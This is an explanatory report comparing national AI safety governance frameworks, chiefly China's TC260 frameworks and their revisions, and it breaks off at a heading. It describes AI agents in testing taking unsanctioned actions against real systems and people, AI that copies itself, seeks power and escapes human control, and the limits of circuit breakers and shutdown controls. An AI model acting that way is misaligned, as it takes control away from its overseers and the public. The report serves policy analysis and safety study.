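# National AI safety governance frameworks outside the European Union

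## What a national AI safety framework is

A national AI safety framework is a document in which a government body sets out, for the whole country, the risks of artificial intelligence, the principles that developers and users should follow, and the measures it recommends. The European Union instead adopted the AI Act of 2024, which legally binds companies. Elsewhere, governments rely mostly on guidance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from a sample that includes the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law.

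Frameworks come from different kinds of public body. China's comes from a standards body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) opens with the aim of building consensus on AI safety among governments, companies, research institutes and individuals. An Indian ministry published guidelines in November 2025. Britain's framework appeared in 2023 as a white paper, a policy document that ministers often publish before drafting a bill. Australia published a voluntary standard in 2024, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, maintains a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

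A framework's form affects what happens after it is published. A body like TC260 writes many technical standards, which are detailed agreed specifications that are voluntary unless a law or regulator requires them. SESEC, the office of a European standards expert posted to China, expected new Chinese standards largely to follow the basic elements of China's framework. A white paper has no similar process for developing it into standards, so it depends on regulators or ministers to act on it.

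### Non-binding guidance and the law around it

"Non-binding" guidance consists of a public body's recommendations, which nobody is legally required to follow or penalized for ignoring. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than legislation does. It scores detail and legal force separately, so Singapore, for instance, can score well for specifying a practice and get a different score for whether anyone must adopt it. A statute, or law passed by a legislature, can also have weak enforcement provisions. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, contains no fines for companies.

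General law applies to AI regardless of any AI guidance. Suppose a shop's chatbot leaks customers' addresses and misstates their right to a refund. The data protection authority can act over the addresses and the consumer regulator over the refunds, and neither needs to show that the shop departed from AI guidance. If an AI-controlled heater burns someone, product liability law applies in the same way. Following the guidance does not in itself exempt anyone from these laws. Governments accepted this early on. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that existing rules on human rights, consumer protection, personal data, intellectual property and competition are already relevant to AI.

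A non-binding document can therefore contain many duties that are binding under other rules. TC260 issued a guideline of this type in May 2026. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), it gathers existing legal requirements and common industry practice into one reference, mainly to help smaller firms, and creates no new rules. A company would be mistaken to treat the whole text as optional, because the legal requirements in it still apply.

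General law, though, leaves a gap where the frameworks are most ambitious. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. They enforce duties on the actors they already supervised, such as online platforms, banks and organisations that buy AI, but usually not on the company that trained the underlying model. Prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators generally cannot enforce them until somebody misuses a system.

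### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have a similar structure, and China's has every part of it. TC260's framework starts with principles, including a people-centred approach and room for innovation, as the legal news service DataGuidance reported in *China* (2024). It then classifies the risks, proposes technical and organisational measures against them, and gives separate safety advice to different groups of people who make or use AI.

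A hypothetical example shows how the parts connect. The principle is privacy, and the risk is that a model repeats personal details from its training data. The measures are to filter the data before training and to test the finished model for leaks. The developer, who builds the model, filters the data. The deployer, who puts the model into a product or service, checks for leaks again before connecting it to customer records. The user avoids pasting other people's medical letters into the chat.

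Not every government's framework has all of these parts. The British white paper sets out five principles and leaves existing regulators to interpret them in their own fields. Singapore's original framework is strongest on measures, with practices for a firm's internal governance, operations, communication with the public and human involvement in decisions.

It can be hard to tell which firm a recommendation applies to. A recommendation about a *model* concerns its developer, while one about a *system*, the finished product built around the model, can concern whoever assembled or deployed it. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 official definitions of general-purpose AI or closely related terms. Half describe a model, and only four clearly describe a system. Many of the others name both or just refer to "AI" or "technology", so a firm has to guess whether the advice is for it or for its supplier.

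### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Risk management is the cycle of identifying, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks. For example, a developer might work out how a criminal could misuse a model, have a red team attack the model to find its weaknesses, and restrict access based on the results. After release, the developer watches for incidents and repeats the cycle. The report places governance, the arrangements that determine who in an organisation is accountable for each step, at the centre of this cycle. It also notes that evidence on how well these practices work outside the laboratory remains limited.

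Risk grading sorts AI systems or their uses into levels, with stricter measures for higher levels. Some schemes grade by use, ranking software that screens job applicants above software that recommends films. Others grade by capability, often estimated from the amount of computation used in training. This estimate may be becoming less reliable, because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a threshold on training computation does not take into account.

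A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on it. Those products inherit the abilities and flaws it acquires in training, so one flaw can appear in a hospital and a bank at the same time. Governments have had difficulty defining this class of models. Just over two-thirds of the definitions in the Schwab sample omit the ability to do varied tasks, which is the defining feature, and many describe only the type of content a model produces.

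An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as using software tools, with limited human direction. It may change something in the outside world before anyone reviews its actions. This is one route to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, while Schwab and colleagues also count systems that resist or get round human oversight. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute described nineteen milder incidents, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

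The British institute is an AI safety institute, a type of public body that tests advanced models and advises governments on their risks. Some of these institutes use another name, and Britain's replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. They mostly have no powers beyond testing, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the Schwab sample can act on what they find.

### Shared origins

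National frameworks resemble one another partly because they have common ancestors. The oldest is the OECD Recommendation, whose principles people usually call the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted it in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
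- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which also takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles taken from the Recommendation. This brought the ideas to China and India, which are not OECD members. By the time the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, an account of the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the original OECD principles. The revision put more weight on safety. Under it, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

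Britain's five principles of 2023 clearly resemble the OECD's. They are safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The last has a counterpart in the OECD's transparency principle, under which people harmed by an AI output should get enough information to challenge it.

The Recommendation appeals to everyone who builds or runs AI, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) emphasises that it is addressed to governments. A government that wanted companies to act on the principles therefore had to write its own rules or guidance. The Hiroshima Process addressed companies more directly. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023), a group of seven large advanced economies, welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary (European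 Commission, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). Earlier texts covered AI systems in general, and the code was the first multilateral one to single out the most advanced models by their capability.

Two days later Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU had agreed a declaration there on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The declaration highlighted misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control, which the OECD principles had covered only in general terms. The agreement was broad but limited, and a smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI companies as participants, but not China or India.

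China's framework has a second source, since TC260 presents it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's 2023 diplomatic proposal. None of these sources is legally binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes both the OECD principles and the summit declarations as soft law, meaning norms without legal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but Schwab and colleagues conclude that it places no duties on signatories that are specific to general-purpose models.

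### Why governments choose guidance

Speed is the reason officials can defend most easily. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. TC260 revised its framework in 2025 and again in 2026, faster than most legislatures could amend a statute. The argument works well for technical details, such as how to test an agent, but less well for basic duties, such as reporting a serious accident to a regulator, which would be much the same whatever the models could do.

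Uncertainty is another reason for governments to use guidance. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Guidance lets a government act before the data are conclusive, and mistakes in it are easy to correct.

Another reason is economic, since governments want AI companies to invest and worry that firms will move to places with looser rules. The OECD Recommendation refers to preserving economic incentives to innovate, and a US executive order of January 2025 explicitly aimed to remove barriers to AI development. This reason is the most difficult to test because it is hard to establish how much investment a binding rule would drive away.

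Smaller powers also struggle to regulate foreign developers. Most leading models come from the United States and China, so other governments must deal with products from companies that, in the words of Schwab and colleagues, they cannot "license or tax". Some governments may realistically be able to offer these companies only advice.

The obvious objection to all this is that nobody has to obey. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The objection is strongest for developers of the most capable models, because no jurisdiction outside the EU in the Schwab sample places a binding duty on them to have their models evaluated. Officials also tend to be more precise in documents that aren't binding. Nearly half of the guidance and strategy documents define the class of AI they cover, compared with five of the twenty binding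 instruments.

Guidance can still have more force than its legal status suggests if a government makes compliance a condition of selling to the state, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, or if a regulator writes a recommendation into a rule. Otherwise, it relies on goodwill and reputation.

Seven countries show the range of what governments have tried without a comprehensive AI law that penalises companies. China and the United States have the largest AI industries and organise public authority in very different ways. Singapore and Japan rely heavily on guidance for industry, Britain on its existing regulators, and India on voluntary guidelines alongside a new data protection law. Like Britain, Australia planned binding rules and then relied on guidance. Prabhakar and colleagues chose six of the seven for their comparison because of these contrasts, and they warn that such a selection does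 not represent governments in general. South Korea tests the alternative with its AI Basic Act, a statute covering the whole economy that took effect on 22 January 2026.

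## China's first framework, 2024

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, during China Cybersecurity Week, an annual online security awareness event. The CAC orchestrated the release, according to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a September 2025 Geopolitechs newsletter article. The English version is about thirty short pages long. Compliance is voluntary, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, notes that the framework gives no concrete guidance on carrying out its recommendations.

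### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping, China's president, introduced the Initiative behind the framework in October 2023. It is a short statement of how China thinks the world should govern AI. The English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), mostly addresses other governments. In it, China argues that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, opposes the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs, and objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

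Much of the framework's vocabulary comes from this text. Both documents use the phrases "people-centered approach", "AI for good" and "tiered and category-based management", and both call for testing by risk level. The framework also lists China's complaint about supply chains as a risk, includes its objection to foreign interference in the entry on "cognitive warfare", and includes its support for an AI institution within the United Nations in a governance measure. This is why a document published by a cybersecurity standards committee contains several foreign policy positions.

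Under the Initiative, organisations that develop AI should ensure that it "always remains under human control". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found almost the same wording in ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in 2021. The framework instead gives the equivalent advice to government departments and other organisations that *use* AI in key sectors. TC260's ten recommendations to developers do not mention human control, though one is to develop reliable "alignment algorithms", methods for keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values.

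TC260 published an English translation alongside the Chinese text, which suggests that it wanted foreign readers. SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* describes the result as a neutral "toolbox" that other countries could adapt. The framework is less neutral than this implies, because it treats other countries' export restrictions as a safety risk. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) thought the 2025 revision was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, partly because the framework had already led to Chinese standards and partly because the revision was released at Cybersecurity Week instead of the United Nations meetings a week later. Version 1.0 came out at the same domestic event a year earlier, so the second reason applies to it too.

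### The meaning of *anquan*

The framework's Chinese title contains the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. TC260 chose "safety" for its English title. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), as did Qiu (2024) in the China Daily article *Governance framework promotes AI security*. TC260's own translation uses "safety and security" in some headings.

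English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate attacks, and many AI researchers use "AI safety" more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from very capable systems. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan notes that it can cover extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. TC260 could therefore treat a chatbot's invented facts, the theft of a model and hostile propaganda as *anquan* risks in one document.

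Analysts disagree about which of these meanings matters most to the Chinese leadership. According to Sheehan, senior Communist Party figures who spoke of "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI seemed for years to mean national security and China's own control over the technology. Sheehan saw signs of a change in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a meeting of Party leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI safety. The call appeared near passages on food and drug safety and biological hazards, while AI-generated content was covered in a separate section. Sheehan concluded in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024) that Chinese and Western scientists might now be talking at least partly about the same thing.

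Colville was more sceptical a year later. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points to a later Chinese standard for generative AI that lists breaches of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks.

Version 1.0 fits both views. TC260's English text never mentions socialist values, and it lists harmful content as only one of 26 risks, though that entry includes threats to "ideological security". But TC260 does not rank the risks, so their number and order are weak evidence of its priorities. China's binding rules are better evidence, and Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind them.

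### Four principles

The framework opens with eleven general commitments, followed by four principles:

- **Inclusive and prudent.** Leave room for research and new uses, but act in good time against risks to national security, the public interest or individual rights.
- **Agile.** Follow the technology closely and adjust the measures as the risks change.
- **Technology and management together.** Combine engineering fixes with government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny.
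- **Open and cooperative.** Share good practice across borders and work towards a global system of AI governance.

Two of the eleven commitments can conflict. One is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and another makes preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". TC260 gives no rule for choosing between them, so a company with a promising model and an unresolved flaw can't tell from the principles whether to delay the launch. Chinese policy advisers have a stock answer to the general question of how to balance development and security. Sheehan quotes an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which makes slow progress an *anquan* problem too.

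### The 26 risks

TC260 divides the risks into thirteen inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and thirteen application risks, which come from how people use it.

| Group | Half | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Inherent | Decisions nobody can explain; bias; poor robustness; theft and tampering; unreliable output; adversarial attack |
| Data | Inherent | Illegal collection or use; harmful or poisoned training data; poor annotation; leaks |
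| AI systems | Inherent | Defects and backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure; supply chain disruption |
| Cyberspace | Application | Harmful content; confusion about what is real, including fooled identity checks; leaks through careless use; cyberattacks; flaws passed on from reused models |
| Real world | Application | Harm to people and the economy from faulty systems; crime; misuse of dual-use technology |
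| Cognitive | Application | "Information cocoons"; "cognitive warfare" |
| Ethical | Application | Discrimination and a wider "intelligence divide"; challenges to the social order; AI becoming uncontrollable |

These are kinds of risk, and the framework does not rate how serious each one is. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets requirements for each level.

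Many of the inherent risks are ordinary engineering problems. A generative model may hallucinate, presenting false content as fact. An attacker may make small changes to an image so that a model misreads it (an adversarial attack) or add false examples to the training data (poisoning). Training data may also be poorly annotated because the people who label it make mistakes or work from incomplete instructions, and the model learns from the errors.

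TC260 lists supply chain disruption as an inherent risk, warning that "certain countries", which it does not name, may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. However, an export ban is a foreign government's decision and has little to do with how AI works. As a technical measure, TC260 recommends that companies consider the security of their suppliers and repair flaws in hardware and software, but this would not restore their supply of chips. Elsewhere in the document, it recommends that anyone who provides AI models abroad comply with export controls.

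One application risk is the "information cocoon", usually called a filter bubble in English, in which a service learns what a person likes and shows them little else. Another is "cognitive warfare", which covers fake news, images and videos, extremist propaganda, and social media bots that influence what people discuss. It also includes interference in other countries' internal affairs, a long-standing concern of Chinese diplomacy.

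The ethical group is the most mixed. One entry covers AI that changes "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and so unsettles the social order. Sheehan and Singer call its treatment of labour brief and ambiguous, and TC260 wrote more about jobs in the 2025 revision. The next entry describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The entry is a single sentence and does not explain which systems might do these things, how likely this is, or why self-awareness is on the list, since a program can copy itself without being aware of anything. Elsewhere in the text, "loss of control" has a more ordinary meaning and refers to malfunctions in fields such as transport and energy.

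### From risks to countermeasures

TC260 recommends 21 numbered technical measures. A table at the end lists the 26 risks, with the numbers of the relevant technical measures beside each. Another column lists governance measures by group of risks. All thirteen application risks, for example, share the same five governance measures.

The table works reasonably well for inherent risks. It pairs illegal data collection with measure 4.1.2(a), on following data protection rules at every stage from collection to deletion, and poor annotation with 4.1.2(e), on using accurate and diverse data from legitimate sources.

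The application half is less reliable. For cyberattacks, the only technical measure is to protect a model from tampering while it runs, which would not stop a criminal from using an intact model to write phishing emails. The row on harm from faulty systems, which includes self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, lists only measure 4.2.2(b). That measure is about tracing an AI system's users to prevent things like the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. The reference may be a clerical error. Measure 4.2.4(b), on emergency controls in key sectors, would fit much better.

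#### Misuse of dual-use technology

TC260 is concerned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Its entry on dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, also covers AI that automatically finds software vulnerabilities and helps build cyberweapons.

The table lists two technical measures. Under 4.2.2(a), providers should limit a service to what its users need, remove features that people might abuse and keep the system within a "preset scope". Under 4.2.2(b), they should improve their ability to trace how people use it. For example, a company that sells a chemistry assistant to paint manufacturers would block requests for help with making toxic agents, because its customers don't need that help, and keep enough records to notice a customer whose questions suggested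 an attempt to make a chemical weapon.

This advice is sensible for a specialised product with known customers, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no narrow scope. It fails almost completely for an open model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can no longer see the users or restrict what they do. TC260 nevertheless recommends open-source release in its governance measures. According to Sheehan and Singer, the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models came only with the 2025 revision.

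The row also omits the most relevant measure in the document, 4.1.2(c), under which developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. Excluding this data would offer some protection even after a developer released a model openly. The table lists the measure under harmful training data and data leaks, so a reader who looked up weapons would not find it.

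#### AI "becoming uncontrollable"

The table lists one technical measure, 4.2.4(b), for AI that escapes human control. Under this measure, AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency management and control measures. The key sectors are government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health.

In an electricity grid, this could mean that engineers can disconnect an AI system within seconds and run the network by hand. That would help with many kinds of failure, but it does not match the risk that TC260 describes. A system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere would survive the disconnection, and it might never have been used in a key sector. The measure also applies to systems already in use, while a model could develop dangerous abilities earlier, during training or the developer's internal tests.

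The table does not connect other relevant parts of the framework to this risk. It lists research on explainability, which might help people notice that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, beside the risks from models and algorithms. It lists incident reporting and emergency drills beside the risks from AI systems. The row on uncontrollable AI contains the same five governance measures that apply to information cocoons.

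#### How mature the text is

Some of these problems are cross-referencing errors that would be easy to fix, but others are more serious. In the framework, TC260 does not recommend that developers test whether a model can copy itself, deceive its operators or help someone make a weapon, and it does not say what results should lead a developer to withhold a model. That autumn, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, similarly argued that the framework gives substantial attention to risks from the most advanced AI but that most of its technical measures are not aimed at them.

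*Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes earlier technical guidance, from February 2024, in which TC260 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement but set no tests for them. A later draft of the corresponding national standard omitted these risks.

Version 1.0 is good evidence that TC260, a Chinese standards body working under the CAC, took extreme risks seriously enough to name them in an official text, but weak evidence that anyone had worked out what to do about them. TC260 acknowledged that the measures would need continuous updating, and Geopolitechs compares this version to a "declaration" of goals.

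### Ten governance measures

Technical measures are for developers, service providers and users. The ten governance measures are broader, and many of them would need action from the government:

1. Sort AI systems by features, function and use, test them according to their risk level, and register some of them.
2. Make AI services traceable, with digital certificates for public systems and labels on AI output.
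3. Improve the rules on data security and personal information.
4. Promote responsible research and use, including ethical review and high-quality datasets.
5. Strengthen supply chains through open-source technology and joint development of chips and software.
6. Advance research on explainability.
7. Share information about threats and incidents, and prepare emergency plans.
8. Train specialists in AI safety.
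9. Educate the public, handle complaints, and encourage industry codes that go further than regulation.
10. Cooperate internationally, including on an AI institution within the UN.

Almost every sentence in this part begins with "we should", and TC260 rarely says who "we" are. It names no ministry and sets no deadlines. Regulators still acted quickly on some of the proposals. The CAC published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content five days after the framework came out.

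The registration proposal could have the largest effect on companies. TC260 suggests registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a threshold, along with systems in specific industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design through maintenance. The framework does not specify the threshold, how to measure it, or which agency would keep the register.

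DLA Piper interpreted this as a possible relaxation. It said that Chinese rules at the time required the authorities to assess and approve all AI systems, whereas under the proposal they would assess only those above the threshold or in the chosen industries. That would be a significant change, particularly for foreign companies that serve Chinese users from abroad. But TC260 proposes registration for some systems and does not propose exempting the rest from any requirement. DLA Piper may also overstate the existing requirement, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes as a CAC review before companies offer *generative* AI products to the public.

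The first measure also takes a step toward risk grading, since TC260 wants testing to depend on risk levels. TC260 did not define those levels in the 2024 framework and returned to the task in 2025.

### Advice for four groups

The final and most practical part of the framework has 35 recommendations for four groups: developers, service providers, users in key sectors and general users. An AI tool that helps a hospital read X-rays would involve all four groups.

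Under the framework, the developer should check the training data for bias, test the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment where errors do no harm), write a detailed report on any problems, and be able to return to an earlier version. It should also find out how well the product tolerates interference and tell providers and users the result.

The service provider, which sells the tool to the hospital, should publish the tool's capabilities and limits. It should review the developer's statement of responsibility, so that people can trace a fault back to the underlying model. Its contract should give it the right to end the service early if the hospital misuses the tool. Once the tool is running, the provider should monitor it for risks and make sure it keeps working at a minimum level during a fault or an attack.

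As a user in a key sector, the hospital should assess the risks before it adopts the tool, audit it regularly and avoid relying on it completely for decisions. It should also record the cases in which staff reject the AI's decision, and analyse the differences. Over time, those records would show whether doctors were catching the tool's errors or overruling it when it was right. The hospital should also be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

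The framework advises general users, such as a patient who tries a similar tool at home, to choose reputable providers, read the terms of service, avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily and protect children from excessive use.

If the X-ray tool began to miss tumours, the provider should promptly report the problem to the "competent authorities". TC260 does not identify those authorities, define a reportable incident or set a time limit.

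## China's second and third frameworks, 2025 and 2026

TC260 has revised its framework twice, both times for Cybersecurity Week. It published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Both are voluntary, like the first version. Version 2.0 added a way to grade risks and a principle on preventing loss of control, because version 1.0 had been weak on both subjects. Version 3.0 is largely a response to AI agents, and in it TC260 treats some kinds of uncontrolled behaviour as something models have already shown.

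### Why TC260 revised the framework in 2025

In the preface to version 2.0, TC260 said that AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). TC260 pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to small, efficient open models, which made it much easier for organisations to run their own AI.

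China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, alongside leading laboratories, universities and state technical bodies. They think this breadth could help the framework serve as a technical reference and a basis for later policy. It also means that the framework advises some of the companies that helped write it.

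TC260 also reorganised the practical advice, which was addressed to four groups of people in version 1.0 and is arranged in version 2.0 by the stages of an AI product's life: research and development, deployment, operation and use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures across these stages and compares the new version to an "instruction manual". For example, a company should check other firms' tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keep logs and watermark the output during operation. Jiang mentions a recommendation that governments use deepfake detectors when publishing information and that courts use them when collecting evidence.

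### Risks to society as a whole

Version 1.0 divided risks into flaws in the technology and problems in its use. In version 2.0, TC260 added a third class, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. A translation program could work perfectly, and nobody might ever misuse it, but it could still put translators out of work. Neither of the original classes had a natural place for that. (Geopolitechs attributes the third class to version 1.0 too, but that version has only two.)

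Employment is the clearest example. In version 2.0, as Jiang quotes it, TC260 says that "the value of labor is weakened" as capital, technology and data become more important, and that demand for traditional labour is already falling markedly as a result.

The class also covers the electricity, land and water that badly planned data centres consume, and emotional dependence on products that imitate people. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 is also concerned that people who rely on AI tools may lose the ability to learn and do research independently, and that biological information may become too widely accessible. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee with no authority over jobs, power stations or schools, so in practice it is using this part of the framework to tell other parts of the government which problems it thinks they will have to deal with.

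### Five levels of risk

Version 1.0 did not grade the risks. Version 2.0 includes a scheme for grading them as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious, based on three criteria. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists these as application scenario (what a system is used for), level of intelligence (how capable and independent it is) and application scale (how widely people use it).

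The table below applies the criteria to two invented systems. The entries and the levels are an illustration and do not come from TC260.

| Criterion | Online shop's customer-service chatbot | Power-grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Answers questions about deliveries and returns; a mistake costs a customer some time or a small sum | Balances the electricity supply; a mistake could cut power to hospitals |
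| Level of intelligence | Writes fluently, but can only look up answers | Plans ahead and switches lines within seconds, without waiting for an engineer |
| Application scale | A million customers, one conversation at a time | One control room, on which a whole region depends |
| Plausible level | Low or moderate | Major, or extremely serious if engineers could not override it |

Scale is the hardest criterion to apply. The chatbot has far more users, but one failure of the controller would affect far more people at once, so a regulator would have to decide which number to count. The levels could also change without any change to the underlying model. The chatbot might move up to "considerable" if the shop let it issue refunds and edit customers' accounts, and the controller might move down if it only made suggestions for engineers to approve.

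A grade therefore applies to a product in a particular setting, so both systems could contain the same general-purpose model and receive different grades. This suits TC260's plan for each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme to their own field. An energy regulator, for example, knows more about blackouts than a cybersecurity committee does. But the plan leaves most of the work to those regulators. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and the official announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, described TC260 as still "exploring" how to grade risks. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

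The criteria are less useful for a model still in development. It has no customers or settled use yet, so its developer can learn very little from two of the three criteria. This became a bigger problem a year later, because several of the most worrying incidents that TC260 describes in version 3.0 happened during tests.

TC260 uses the same three criteria in version 3.0, whose agile governance principle is to grade risks and then match the measures to the grade. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state radio network CNR, highlights that the new version puts more weight on this matching than earlier ones did.

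### Open-weight models

Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, usually with the government's support. They publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

In version 2.0, TC260 described two dangers of releasing models openly, which it had recommended in 2024. A flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product other companies build on it, and criminals can more easily train their own "malicious models."

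Sheehan and Singer consider it significant that officials acknowledged these dangers, but find the technical response "unsatisfying". TC260 proposed only that people do more to assess how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. An assessment might reveal a flaw, but it would not repair the copies that other companies had already downloaded. It would affect criminals even less, because they have no reason to carry one out.

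In version 3.0, TC260 analysed the problem more closely by comparing the weaknesses of open and closed models. According to TC260, the developer of a closed model designs the safety mechanisms alone, outsiders find them hard to audit, and users cannot adjust them. Other people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy at once.

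The comparison is fair, though it is also convenient for Chinese companies. These companies have promoted open models partly by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. According to the same report, experts are concerned that people can alter and redistribute these models with little oversight.

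Version 3.0 also lists acts prohibited for people who download and use open models. The presenter of a programme on the state broadcaster CCTV called these red lines, according to a transcript on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The list is more specific than a call for further assessment. Companies that care about their standing with regulators may well follow it, but it is less likely to deter people who want to build malicious models.

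### Knowledge about weapons

In version 2.0, TC260 explained more precisely than before how AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Developers train models on large and varied collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons. Some products also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches other documents and uses what it finds to answer. TC260 was concerned that extremists or terrorists could combine the model's knowledge with the retrieved information. Sheehan and Singer describe this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

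One countermeasure, much as in version 1.0, is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. This addresses only half of the problem TC260 describes, because if a model can search for documents after training, its developer also has to control what it can find.

### Loss of control in version 2.0

Version 2.0 added a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", to the four from 2024. TC260 also added to its description of AI escaping human control, writing that this might follow a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence.

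As a countermeasure, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Judging by their names, the first would cut a system off when its behaviour crosses a set limit, and the second would let a person stop it at once. These measures are more concrete than the general emergency measures in version 1.0, and they would help with many ordinary failures. They would help less with the sudden leap that TC260 describes, because an automatic limit depends on its designers correctly guessing what dangerous behaviour will look like.

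TC260 also attached an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, which lists human control first. Under this principle, a human control system should cover the critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". Another principle is value alignment, meaning that a system's behaviour should fit human values.

According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity expert at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had made existential risks a policy consideration. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so it is not an independent assessment. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as a useful though imperfect guide to how influential scholars understand a text.

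They were cautious about what the changes would mean in practice. They thought Beijing still prioritised development over risk, and that control of politically sensitive content would probably remain central. But they thought the added technical detail might be giving "real weight" to safety statements that had until then been mostly symbolic.

### Agents in the year before version 3.0

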